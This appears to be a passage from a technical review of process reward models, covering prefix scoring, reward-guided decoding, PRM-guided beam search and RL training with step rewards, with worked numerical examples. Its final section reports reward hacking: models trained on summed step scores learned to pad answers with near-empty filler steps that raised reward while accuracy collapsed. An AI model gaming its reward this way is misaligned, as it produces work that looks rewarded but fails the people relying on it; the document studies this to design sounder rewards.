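The average result over rollouts is a natural score for an unfinished chain that the same policy will finish, because no opponent picks out the one continuation that fails. If one of eight rollouts fails, the chain still has about a 7 in 8 chance of success. In chess, the average can be high even when the opponent has a reply that refutes the move.

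Delay only made White's loss worse in Berliner's position, but a model can revise its text, so it may find the mistake during the extra steps in a chain.

Researchers have to decide what counts as a step in a solution, whereas the rules of chess define a ply. *The Lessons* splits solutions at blank lines, while Zhou and colleagues cut their training solutions at fixed fractions of the length. A cut by length can fall in the middle of a calculation, much as a fixed-depth search can stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

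A process reward model can score only the written chain, which may not contain all the reasoning of the model that wrote it. A chess position, by contrast, shows nearly everything that affects the rest of the game.

Finally, every finished chess game has an exact result, but only some finished chains do. A system can compare a numerical answer with the known one, although a match does not prove that the reasoning was sound. Free-text answers, such as those to many medical questions, are harder to check. Code allows a stricter test because a system can run a finished program on many inputs, but it generally cannot test a half-written one this way. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the reliable results from finished programs to improve the noisy rollout labels of unfinished ones. They adjust the labels so that a PRM trained on them scores finished programs more accurately.

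## Reward models trained on complete outputs and used on partial ones

For tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving advice or writing a summary, developers collect pairs of complete responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train an outcome reward model on those choices. Many systems use this reward model to score text that a language model is still writing.

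### Choosing the next token with a reward model

For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training usually minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a difference between scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

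In reward-guided generation, the language model proposes several likely next tokens, and the program ranks each token v by

score(v) = log π(v | x, z) + β r(x, z + v)

where z is the prefix, π is the language model's probability for the token, and β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose β is 1.5. A token with probability 0.5 and reward 0.2 scores −0.39, while one with probability 0.2 and reward 1.0 scores −0.11, so the program ranks the less likely token first. Other systems sample whole blocks of text and keep the block with the highest reward.

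This method needs no further training of the language model, and the reward model can be much smaller. But the method requires scores for prefixes, and the loss above is computed only on complete responses.

### Why the training leaves prefix scores open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give any score at all to a partial response. Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and the training data contain one pair of answers. These two reward models fit the data equally well:

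| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "No, colds are viral." (preferred) | 2 | 2 |
| "Yes, they will help." (rejected) | −1 | −1 |
| "No" | 1 | −2 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 1 |

Both models have a loss of 0.05, but they rank the first words in opposite orders. If the language model assigns the two words equal probability, Model 1 steers it to "No" and Model 2 steers it to "Yes", even though Model 2 gives the answer that starts with "Yes" a lower score.

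The proof treats a response's score as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training determines only the total, so two models can give the same answer a score of 2 but divide it differently among the tokens. In Model 1, "No" contributes 1 and the rest of the answer contributes 1, while in Model 2, "No" contributes −2 and the rest contributes 4. In the extreme case, every token except the last contributes 0, and the reward has no influence on the text until the final token.

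The theorem describes what the loss permits, which may differ from what a trained network does. A network uses the same weights for texts of every length, so some of what it learns from complete responses may carry over to prefixes.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven reward models built on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given two complete responses, they picked the preferred one 84–94% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they did so 48–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

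The first halves contained useful information. Nikulkov retrained the models with two extra penalties, one for the gap between each token's score and the final score, and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. These correspond to temporal-difference learning with λ = 1 and λ = 0. Accuracy on the first halves rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the ordinary model's scores were noisy throughout.

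*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) found a similar weakness on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Ordinary reward models gave the higher score to the beginning of the preferred response 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50. Even a perfect judge may learn very little from five tokens, so the small improvement by 50 tokens is stronger evidence of the weakness.

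### Giving each prefix the label of its response

The repair that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 is to train on prefixes too. If people preferred one complete response to another, the first i tokens of the winner also count as preferred to the first i tokens of the loser:

L_i = −log σ(r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l))

People don't have to compare unfinished texts, which they find difficult. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores also have a definite meaning, because for two prefixes a and b, σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the probability, in the training data, that a response beginning with a beats one beginning with b.

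Rashid and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate reward model to judge the finished text. The average reward was 1.57 with a reward model trained only on complete responses and 2.36 with the new one. Some of that gain came from a different way of choosing tokens. When both methods always took the top-ranked token, the new one averaged 2.06. On a dialogue task, the two methods' results were too close to separate.

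A year later, several of the same researchers published an objection to their own repair. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, show that inherited labels can underrate the beginning of the best response. Their proof uses four responses and three comparisons, which could look like this for a question about the capital of Australia:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Winning first word |
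|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra, though many people guess Sydney." | "Canberra." | It's |
| "Canberra." | "It's Sydney." | Canberra |
| "Canberra." | "It's Melbourne." | Canberra |

The best answer begins with "It's", but that word wins only one comparison in three. Training therefore sets σ(r(It's) − r(Canberra)) to 1/3, which puts "It's" about 0.69 below "Canberra". As a result, the reward steers the language model away from the best answer. If the best answer were missing from the data, "It's" would lose every comparison, and training would keep pushing its score down.

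The low score would be right for a language model that usually continues "It's" with the wrong city. But the counts come from the responses people happened to compare, and the language model now generating text may continue "It's" differently.

Rashid and colleagues make the same objection to averages over rollouts. In their example, one prefix leads to endings worth 6 and −6 with equal probability, so its average is 0. Another always leads to an ending worth 4. The second prefix has the higher average, although the best response starts with the first. Choosing the second is right if the language model finishes the text unaided. If the reward keeps steering later tokens, the first prefix is better only if steering raises the chance of the ending worth 6 from one half to more than five in six.

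Their alternative, called FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best ending. Training makes the score of each prefix match the highest score among its one-token extensions:

V(z) = max over v of V(z + v)

The model scores every possible next token in one call, while the earlier methods needed a separate call for each candidate. On 100 Reddit posts, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05 in 5 minutes, compared with 1.56 in 31 minutes for inherited labels.

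With unlimited training data, FaRMA is guaranteed to rank the best response's prefixes at least as high as any others. In practice, most tokens in the vocabulary never followed a given prefix in training, but FaRMA still takes the maximum score over all of them. If the model overrates one of these tokens, the maximum can pass the error back to earlier prefixes, much as minimax passes an overrated position's score back to the root.

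### Evidence that ordinary partial scores can help

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, report that partial scores can predict final ones without special training. They took 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, generated responses with one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored them with one small reward model trained on human preferences. Responses were up to 128 tokens long, divided into blocks of 32. The table compares each response's partial and final scores.

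| Text scored | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| First three blocks | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's τ compares their order. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.42 means that the partial and final scores put 71% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.84 means 92%.

These results do not contradict the theorem, but they show that this reward model's scores were far from arbitrary on these prompts. The high figure after three blocks is partly to be expected, because those blocks make up at least three quarters of the response. The figure for the first block, a correlation of 0.51, is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.27 to 0.69 if each prompt had one response.

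A correlation across different prompts can also overstate how useful the scores are. Some prompts may get high scores whatever the response, and this alone would make partial and final scores rise together, but a system that guides generation has to choose between continuations of the same prompt. The test also compared the reward model's partial scores only with its own final scores, so it doesn't measure whether people would agree with either.

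How a system presents a prefix may explain part of the difference from Nikulkov's results. Nikulkov read the scores before the marker that normally ends a response, at positions where training had never used the output. A reward model that receives the prefix as a separate text can treat it as a short but complete response. Where the text is cut also matters. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, score image captions only at the ends of sentences, because half a word can lower the score of a better caption.

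Quamar and colleagues' search results are stronger evidence that partial scores help. Their method samples many candidates for the first block, keeps the highest-scoring one, and samples fewer for each later block. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat best-of-30 selection for all eight language models they tried while generating the same number of tokens. They also found that candidates' scores varied most in the first block, so the search has the most to choose from where partial scores predict final scores least accurately.

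### Training for two kinds of agreement

Xie and colleagues want a prefix's score to agree with the score of the complete response and with what people think of the text so far. The first property, which they call score consistency, requires that if response A scores at least as high as response B, every prefix of A scores at least as high as the prefix of B with the same length. They prove that a reward model with this property can guide a language model to the response that the reward model scores highest.

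Full consistency can prevent a reward model from distinguishing between two choices. In the Canberra example, the best answer beats "Canberra.", so "It's" must score at least as high as "Canberra". But "Canberra." beats "It's Sydney.", so "Canberra" must also score at least as high as "It's". The two words therefore tie, and the system finds the best answer only if it happens to break the tie in favor of "It's".

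To train their model, SP-PRM, Xie and colleagues cut pairs of responses at random lengths and let the prefixes inherit the labels. A second reward model, trained on complete responses, then checks each pair. If it scores the loser's prefix at least as high as the winner's, the pair is dropped. Otherwise the pair gets a weight of 1/H, where

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with p = σ(gap between the two scores)

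H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A gap of 2 gives a weight of about 2.7, and a gap of 0.2 gives about 1.5, so clear cases get more weight.

The second model was trained on complete responses but scores prefixes, which the 2024 theorem shows is risky. However, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges, and report that strong reward models of this type agreed with these two language models about which prefix was better more than 65% of the time at every length tested.

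SP-PRM raised GPT-4 evaluation scores by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summarising and mathematics. In a beam search over blocks of text, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics from 65.5% to 68%.

In the dialogue tests, using inherited labels alone, without the second model's check, did worse than the original reward model in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it could produce repetitive text. This result conflicts with the gains Rashid and colleagues found for inherited labels, though the two groups used different models and data. It is also unclear how much of SP-PRM's improvement comes from score consistency. After training, the reward models still ordered only about 65% of prefix pairs correctly at 50 tokens.

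### Scoring a half-denoised image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Most reward models expect clean images, so a system that wants to score an intermediate step often predicts the finished image first and scores the prediction. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, called Tweedie's formula:

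x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise increases. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, a pixel has the value 1.0 and the estimated noise is 0.5, the prediction is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875. The network already estimates the noise at every step, so the prediction takes almost no extra computation.

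The formula predicts the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a cat might end up facing left or right, the average is a blur of both, and its reward can differ greatly from the average reward of the two sharp images. If the output is instead a single number, equally likely to end up as −1 or +1, and the reward is its square, the same problem appears. The average outcome is 0, which gets a reward of 0, although both possible outcomes get a reward of 1.

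*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) shows that this error tends to grow with noise. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, steering by the predicted image improved the reward less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. The same was true of a value model trained to score noisy images directly. Yet the early, noisy steps determine the image's composition, and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports that they bring the largest gains in reward.

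One remedy is to look a little further ahead before scoring. *Stepwise Credit Assignment* predicts the finished image in five denoising steps instead of one. Kim moves one step to a less noisy image, applies the value model there, and calculates how to change the current image to raise that value. With Kim's method, rewards were highest when the look-ahead image had 60–80% of the current noise level.

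Removing randomness from the sampling also helps. If the remaining steps are random, an intermediate image can lead to several finished images, so the reward for any one of them is a noisy label for the earlier steps, like the reward for a single rollout in text. *TDM-R1* (2026) uses a generator whose remaining steps are deterministic, so each intermediate image leads to only one finished image. The reward for that finished image is therefore an exact label for every intermediate image that led to it.

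## Search that keeps or discards chains by their prefix scores

Beam search acts on prefix scores at every step, so a misleading score has many chances to do damage.

### Beam search with numbers

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a beam search that keeps the b highest-scoring of K prefixes at each step. The language model then writes K/b next steps for each remaining prefix, giving K candidates again.

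Suppose K = 2 and b = 1. Prefix A scores 0.80, but the language model would finish it correctly only 35% of the time. Prefix B scores 0.60, and the model would finish it correctly 55% of the time. The program keeps A and deletes B, so a single completion has a 35% chance of being correct instead of 55%.

Suppose the fault in A shows up two steps later and every continuation scores below 0.30. B's earlier score of 0.60 would now be the highest, but every remaining candidate descends from A, so sampling more only produces more continuations of A. The program could return to B only if it had stored B and had a rule for backtracking.

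Unlike alpha-beta pruning in chess, beam search can therefore delete the very branch that it should have chosen.

### Which score the search needs

If the search keeps one prefix and completes it once, the right score for a prefix is the chance that the policy writing the rest will succeed from there (see section one). Perfect scores would be 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B.

When the search keeps several prefixes, scoring each one separately may not be enough. Suppose it can keep two of three prefixes, A, B and C, and a program will check the finished answers, so one right answer is enough. B and C rely on the same formula, which holds in 55% of problems of this kind, and both succeed when it holds and fail when it doesn't. A uses an unrelated method that works in 35% of them. Keeping B and C gives a 55% chance of a right answer, while keeping A with either B or C gives 1 − 0.45 × 0.65, or about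 71%, even though A is the least likely to succeed on its own.

Hariri and colleagues point out that the value of continuing a prefix depends on the chains already collected and on how the system will choose among them. If the system takes a majority vote over nine answers and the first eight are split four to four, the ninth chain decides the result, whereas it could not change it if the split were seven to one. A score computed from only the question and one prefix cannot account for the other chains or the selection method.

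Hariri and colleagues also note that for pruning, the order of the competing prefixes often matters more than whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, whose PRM multiplies the chances of surviving each step, point out that beam search ranks both prefixes that share a beginning and entirely different chains. The order therefore has to be right in both comparisons. A PRM that scores algebraic solutions 0.1 higher than equally good geometric ones could rank the chains within each group correctly and still lead the search to discard a geometric chain in favor of a worse algebraic one.

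### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

Sampling more candidates improves the best one but also raises the chance that one of them is badly overrated. Suppose the search keeps one prefix, and one candidate in 20 is like A, with a score of 0.80 and a 35% chance of success. The PRM scores all the others accurately, and the best of them improves as the sample grows but stays below 0.80.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is like A | Success rate of the best other prefix | Average success rate of the prefix kept |
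|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 55% | 51% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% | 46% |
| 64 | 96% | 65% | 36% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a search can get worse while its candidates get better.

Joo and Klabjan derive a lower bound for a related risk. They treat the PRM's score as the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If a step has g viable candidates and d dead ends, the probability that a dead end gets the top score is at least

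Φ(λ/σ)^g × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^d]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Γ is the largest lead of any viable prefix over any dead end before noise is added. λ sets a cut-off and can take any value. The first factor covers every viable prefix staying below the cut-off, and the second covers at least one dead end rising above it. With one viable prefix, Γ = 2σ and λ = 0, the bound is 3% for three dead ends and 38% for 63.

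This calculation assumes that dead ends multiply while the number of viable prefixes stays at one, as with a weak language model on a hard problem. If good and bad candidates grow in proportion and the errors are random and normally distributed, a higher score still indicates a better prefix, and choosing from more candidates does not lower the average quality of the choice. With proportional growth, the average quality falls only if the PRM overrates a particular kind of text, as it does with prefixes like A.

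Joo and Klabjan also show how the risk grows with the number of steps. The search must keep at least one viable prefix at every step, so a 5% risk of losing them all at each step leaves a 60% chance of getting through 10 steps and a 36% chance for 20. Few prefixes make a correct answer impossible, however, so the argument applies better to prefixes from which the model will almost never reach one.

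Keeping more prefixes helps, because a search that keeps four fails only if four dead ends outrank every viable candidate. But if the PRM overrates a certain mistake, it probably overrates every prefix that contains it, and near-copies can fill all four places. Joo and Klabjan therefore select a set of prefixes by maximising

(sum of their scores) − B̃ √(Σ k(i, j))

where k(i, j) runs over all pairs in the set, including each prefix with itself, and is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the candidates are A at 0.80, a near-copy of A at 0.78, and B at 0.60, and B̃ is 0.5. A and its copy get 1.58 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.58, while A and B get 1.40 − 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.69, so B survives.

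### What the experiments found

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes beam search as a way of optimising the PRM. This is risky because the search looks for text that scores well, and such text is correct only as far as the PRM is accurate. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces the problem to 1993 work by Thrun and Schwartz on reinforcement learning, where taking the maximum of noisy estimates biased the result upwards. It also cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which best-of-N selection began to give worse results once N passed a certain size.

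Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes each complete solution independently. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished chain is right. The search sampled eight candidates for every prefix it kept, so it generated far more text than repeated sampling did for the same number of finished chains.

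With one finished chain, search did better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had fallen behind by 16 chains and trailed by about 5 points at 32. The decline was steeper on MATH's competition problems. The table gives search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for the DeepSeekMath model guided by a value model trained on final answers.

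| Finished chains | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took failed searches that had kept 8 of 64 candidates, then sampled rollouts from the candidates at each step. They called a prefix valid if at least one of its rollouts (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the search had discarded every valid prefix at some step. Some of those discards were reasonable, because a prefix can count as valid even if it has only a small chance of leading to the right answer.

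As a remedy, the researchers stopped keeping the eight highest-scoring prefixes and instead drew prefixes at random, giving higher scores only slightly more weight. This almost uniform choice kept a valid prefix more often than the ranking did, by 1.6% on GSM8K and 11.2% on the hardest problems, which shows how poor the rankings were. They measured the gain at the selection steps and did not run whole searches this way.

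Beam search also has lower coverage for a reason unrelated to overrating. Its 32 chains can share most of their early steps, while 32 independent solutions are separate attempts. A system that must return a single answer gains less from the variety of independent solutions.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of a single answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used one language model and one PRM, each with 7 billion parameters.

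| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, using the PRM's last score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.8% |
| Keeping 1 of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Keeping 1 of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| At least one of 8 chains is right | 79.8% |

Best-of-8 and beam search did not differ statistically significantly, but beam search generated considerably more text. Increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help. The last row shows that the language model often produced a right answer that the PRM did not select.

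Cinquin and colleagues also compared the PRM's scores with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a chain and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower on types of problem the PRM had not seen in training. They conclude that the PRM's score is a poor estimate of whether any continuation can succeed. But *The Lessons* trained this PRM to judge whether each step is correct, so the correlation may be weak partly because the PRM was not trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

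Joo and Klabjan's 2026 experiments are less discouraging than their theory. They tested two small language models on four sets of problems, with 16 and with 64 parallel chains. Best-of-N beat PRM-guided beam search in 9 of the 16 comparisons, lost in 5 and tied in 2. Beam search was more accurate with 64 chains than with 16 for both models on all four sets, and with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and 64 chains it beat best-of-N on every set. The 64-chain search also kept 16 prefixes instead of 4, and this extra tolerance for errors may explain why its accuracy did not fall. Selecting for variety as well as score raised Phi's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 70.2%.

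Search results also depend on how the PRM was trained. Gan and colleagues kept four prefixes and tried 4, 8 and 12 next steps for each. With 12 next steps, the larger of their PRMs that allow for repairs beat a value model trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both test sets. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels for steps did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of next steps.

In these results, the gain from search depends on the PRM and on how many prefixes survive each step, and best-of-N is hard to beat. The results do not show that search always gets worse as it grows.

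### Falling step quality in long chains

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives a search many more chances to discard the right chain. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM on such chains. Their explanation is that a step's expected quality follows a concave curve as the chain grows, either rising to a peak and then falling, or falling from the start.

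This differs from the fault in prefix A. Even if the PRM ranked every candidate correctly, a search past the peak would choose among steps that are getting worse on average. The paper proposes stopping the search near the peak, which its system locates from the PRM's scores. In its tests on several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes, this beat both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM.

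PRM scores could, though, fall either because the steps are getting worse or because the PRM had less training on text so far into a chain. The success of the stopping rule suggests that finding the peak is useful, but it does not by itself show which cause is responsible.

### When searching deeper gives worse decisions

Game researchers know a stricter version of this problem. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games a deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, an effect he called pathology.

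A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose every position has two moves and is either a win or a loss for the player to move. At the horizon, each position independently has a 61.8% chance of being a win, which keeps the expected proportion of wins the same at every level of the tree. The static evaluation gets 10% of wins and 10% of losses wrong. A position is lost only if both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so misjudging either move can make a loss look like a win. As the search works back from the horizon, about 12% of its verdicts are wrong after one ply, 14% after two and 19% after four.

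The result assumes that the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated and that evaluation is no more accurate deeper in the tree. Neither assumption holds in chess. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead after either of two quiet moves, so a single wrong score seldom determines the value the search returns. Evaluation also tends to be easier near the end of the game, and some lines reach checkmate, which the program scores exactly.

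Nau's result does not apply directly to chains of reasoning, which have no opponent and no minimax. In a closer case, a 2021 study cited in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* found that deeper tree search with a learned value function can worsen decisions in reinforcement learning.

Chains of reasoning have some of the properties that protect chess search. Prefixes with a common beginning have related prospects, and Cinquin and colleagues found that scores were more reliable near the end. But a chess program passes its deep scores back to the root before it commits to a move, whereas beam search starts discarding prefixes based on early scores, before the more reliable ones are available. This may be one reason best-of-N does so well, since it discards nothing until every chain is complete.

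### Whether Berliner's two forms appear

Berliner's positive horizon effect is a gain taken too early. The nearest equivalent in a chain of reasoning is a step that looks like progress but commits the search to an inferior approach. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves that this happens under certain assumptions. In its setup, a problem at some point requires a rare, difficult step, but the PRM always scores a common, easy step higher. If each sample has a 50% chance of taking the easy step, the chance that at least one of eight samples takes it is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. A search that keeps only the highest-scored step then keeps the easy one and cannot go back, so drawing more samples makes failure more likely.

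The proof assumes the PRM's preference, so it does not show how often real PRMs have it. Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search produced final solutions with fewer steps and tokens than best-of-N. This is consistent with a search that settles too early on an answer that looks good, but a shorter solution can also just be more direct.

The negative form of the horizon effect would be a step that postpones a visible failure. Suppose a prefix scores 0.70 and the next task is a difficult integral. One candidate step attempts the integral, makes an obvious mistake and scores 0.20. Another restates the problem and still scores 0.70. The search keeps the restatement, and it can do the same at the next step. Beam search encourages this because it compares prefixes with the same number of steps, and a chain that has not reached the hard part has had fewer chances to go wrong.

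As in a Go ladder, the delay itself need not lower the score. But unlike the stones in a ladder, the restatement may do little harm, because the model can try the integral again and get it right. Keeping the restatement is a mistake only if the model will keep failing or if the delay uses up space that the solution needs.

The claim that PRM-guided search postpones hard steps rests on an analogy with game search, though the mechanism is plausible. The experiments above measured deleted prefixes, accuracy and the reliability of scores, but did not count steps that only delay. A direct test would run the search on a problem with an unavoidable hard step and check whether chains reach that step later with PRM guidance than with unguided sampling.

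### Search that a language model writes out and ignores

A language model can also search within a single chain, by writing "if I play here, the opponent replies there" before it chooses a move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much this written look-ahead affects the choice of move. They had 27 language models play a tournament of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where players may place a piece on any empty square. They analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, using GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it.

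On average, a model's deepest line was 1.78 plies long, compared with earlier estimates of 4 to 6 for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After Chen and colleagues controlled for this, looking deeper made no significant difference to how often a model won.

They then tried to predict each move from the tree with two rules that used the same static evaluation. The full rule applied minimax to the whole tree, and the shallow rule scored only the positions right after each candidate move. The shallow rule predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. On turns where only one rule was right, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the full rule 512 times.

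This comparison assumes that the static evaluation matches how the models judge positions reasonably well, so Chen and colleagues also tested three models directly. They deleted paragraphs from each model's traces, had it choose a move again from the remaining text, and counted how often the move changed.

| Text about the chosen move that remains | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
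| Only the move and its immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| The deeper lines as well | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

The written reasoning therefore affected the choice, but the deeper lines added almost nothing. However, a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may already contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking deeper. Deleting the deeper lines would then leave that conclusion in place.

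Berliner's programs stopped searching before they reached the damaging reply, whereas in these traces a reply can be written out and still have little effect on the move. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving later replies little weight could be sensible if a model's predictions of later positions are unreliable. They tested only one game, and mathematical reasoning may work differently, because a later line of a calculation usually needs the result of an earlier one.

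## Training language models on prefix scores

Beam search only uses prefix scores to choose between texts, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to adjust the language model's weights. An error in the scores during training can therefore affect everything the model writes afterwards, even when no reward model is running.

### Two uses for a prefix score

In a typical training run on mathematics, a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Training makes the tokens of rewarded responses more likely. The reward does not show which steps helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Prefix scores can help. A PRM's score can serve as an extra reward for each step, or a critic, a value model that learns alongside the policy, can supply a baseline for judging the step.

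The baseline enters through a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a step is than what the policy would do on average. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give the usual formula, which for a step taken from prefix z amounts to

A = r + V(z + step) − V(z)

Here r is any reward the step earns immediately and V is the critic's estimate. If r is 0 and V rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the advantage is 0.3 and training makes the step more likely. If V falls instead, training makes the step less likely. When the estimates are exact, the advantage is the change in the chance of a right answer. An error that raises the estimates before and after the step equally cancels out.

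The standard algorithm with a critic is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same credit.

### Why filler can pay

Suppose a PRM gives every step of a response a score of 0.8, and the reward is the sum of these scores. A response with three steps gets 2.4 and one with ten steps gets 8.0, so a model can raise its reward by adding seven steps that do nothing.

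Now suppose the reward for each step is the change in score, and the question alone scores 0.5. The first step receives 0.3 and every later step receives 0. The total is the last score minus the first, which is 0.3 for both responses, so filler adds no reward.

Rewarding the change in a score is called potential-based reward shaping. Let Φ(z) be the score of prefix z, set Φ to 0 once the response is complete, and let R be the reward for the final answer. The intermediate scores cancel, so the rewards from prefix z onwards add up to

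R − Φ(z)

The next step cannot change Φ(z), because z is already written. The shaping therefore does not change which step is best, even if the scores are wrong. Φ(z) also plays the same role as the critic's baseline, so the two uses of a prefix score are equivalent when training counts all later rewards.

That guarantee has limits. If the program keeps the PRM's score for the complete response instead of setting it to 0, text that fools the PRM at the end still earns more. Training algorithms also often give most weight to rewards soon after a step, to reduce noise. Suppose a flawed step raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next line exposes the flaw and lowers it to 0.2. The flawed step earns +0.4 and the line that exposed it earns −0.7. The algorithm penalizes the flawed step only if it counts both rewards, which sum to −0.3, when judging that step.

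### What models learned to exploit

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding. They used PPO to train a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, combining a reward for right answers with scores from different reward models. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on MATH when it always wrote the most likely token.

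| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Right answer and an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Right answer and the PRM's score for each step | 11.2% |
| Right answer and PRM scores with both corrections below | 31.4% |

The fourth figure comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, since accuracy got much worse later. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model opened with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98. It then wrote steps of a single word or symbol. The PRM scored some of these as low as 0.12, but even those scores added to the total, which reached 146, while a right answer was worth only 5. So a PRM can give filler a low score and still encourage it, if adding a poor step raises the total even slightly.

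Gao and colleagues tried two corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a step scored at 0.9 earns nothing and one scored at 0.3 earns −0.5, so an extra step can never raise the total. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last earns nothing from the PRM. Ten steps each scored at 0.8 therefore earn 0.8 in total.

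Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts the next step's score from the current one, rather than the reverse. The rewards from any step onwards therefore add up to that step's own score, so the step keeps its credit even if later scores fall.

The two corrections removed the damage, but the PRM then added little to accuracy. Across six Qwen models, using the PRM with both corrections changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with the right-answer reward alone. When the models sampled tokens at random, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

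In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that models could also learn to plan without ever solving the problem. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30% on five problem sets, down from 39.5% before training.

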